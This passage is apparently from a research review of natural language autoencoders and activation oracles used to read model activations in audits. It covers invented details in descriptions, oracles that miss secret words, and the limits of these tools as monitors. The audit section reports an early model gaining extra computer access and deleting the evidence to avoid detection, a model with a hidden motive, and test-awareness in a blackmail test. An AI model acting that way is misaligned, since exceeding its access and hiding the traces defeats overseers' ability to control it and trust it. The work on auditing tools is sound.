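In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. The text still contains the clues, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone. The descriptions may make explicit what Qwen's activations contain, but training the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may also have improved its ability to infer these attributes.

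### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Most false claims still fitted the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

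The training objective helps explain these errors, because it rewards text from which the activation can be reconstructed, and a wrong detail on the right topic may hardly worsen the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues on these grounds that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is correct.

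*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction on one published autoencoder, using its reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In a sample of 35, it ranked the right description above versions with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The test also assumed that the original descriptions were true, but they often contain some false details.

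Errors about the text are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 steps of training. Applying these throughout training had made the descriptions vague. But the judge that assigned the rewards ignored claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check, so the method does not directly reduce errors about that state, which matter most in an audit.

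*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first reconstructs a text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions from that text. Researchers can inspect this intermediate text, which preserved more of the source's content than earlier methods did. Because the method aims to recover the input, it is less suited to finding what the model has added.

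Even an accurate description of a model's activations may not explain its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's response. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases.

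### Blind spots

A reader can also leave out something that the activations contain. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave hints without saying it. The researchers trained some oracles on the original Qwen's activations and others on those of a copy with a secret word. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to be especially good at finding "leaf". For copies trained only on the game, in its more cooperative version, the opposite happened:

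| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% |

A linear probe identified the secret word from the copies' activations almost perfectly, but its training and test examples came from the same copies, so it could have learned to recognise each copy by some other trace of its fine-tuning. The 94% in the first row is better evidence that the word itself could be decoded.

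The failure arose inside the oracle. The oracle did not output the word, but a probe on its own late activations could still identify it far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

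A likely reason is that all the oracles learned from the same questions and answers, and only the activations differed. Traces of "leaf" were present throughout the "leaf" oracle's training but did not help it answer, so it may have learned to ignore them. The same could happen to an oracle trained on a model with a real hidden aim.

When an oracle doesn't report a fact, this is stronger evidence that the fact is absent if the oracle reports most facts that are present. Suppose an auditor thinks it 50% likely that a model has a certain secret word, and the oracle never names a wrong one. If the oracle finds 94% of secret words but doesn't name this one, the probability falls to 0.03/0.53, or about 6%. If it finds only 35%, the probability falls to 0.325/0.825, or about 39%. For an unknown kind of secret, the auditor doesn't know this rate, and so can't rule the secret out just because the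 oracle didn't report it.

An autoencoder's output can also omit information because it is reading the wrong layer or tokens. For the Haiku model with the hidden motive, an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. In a blackmail test, readings from 50 sampled tokens revealed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested less often than its own remarks did, because those remarks took up only a small part of a long response. Bazzani and Mossing found that an autoencoder named some secret words more often from an early layer than from the one it was trained on.

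More training does not necessarily improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, they became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Testing a reader on several kinds of planted facts, at several layers and positions, gives some idea of what it misses. Probes can then check for specific facts that it leaves out.

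### Use in later audits

Bazzani and Mossing wrote in November 2026 that natural language autoencoders are common in pre-release model audits. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a weakness to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

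The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how much of a model's activity auditors can examine this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a version that can also read the average activation of up to 256 tokens. Averaging over more tokens made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented information, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. It made secret words harder to find, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply.
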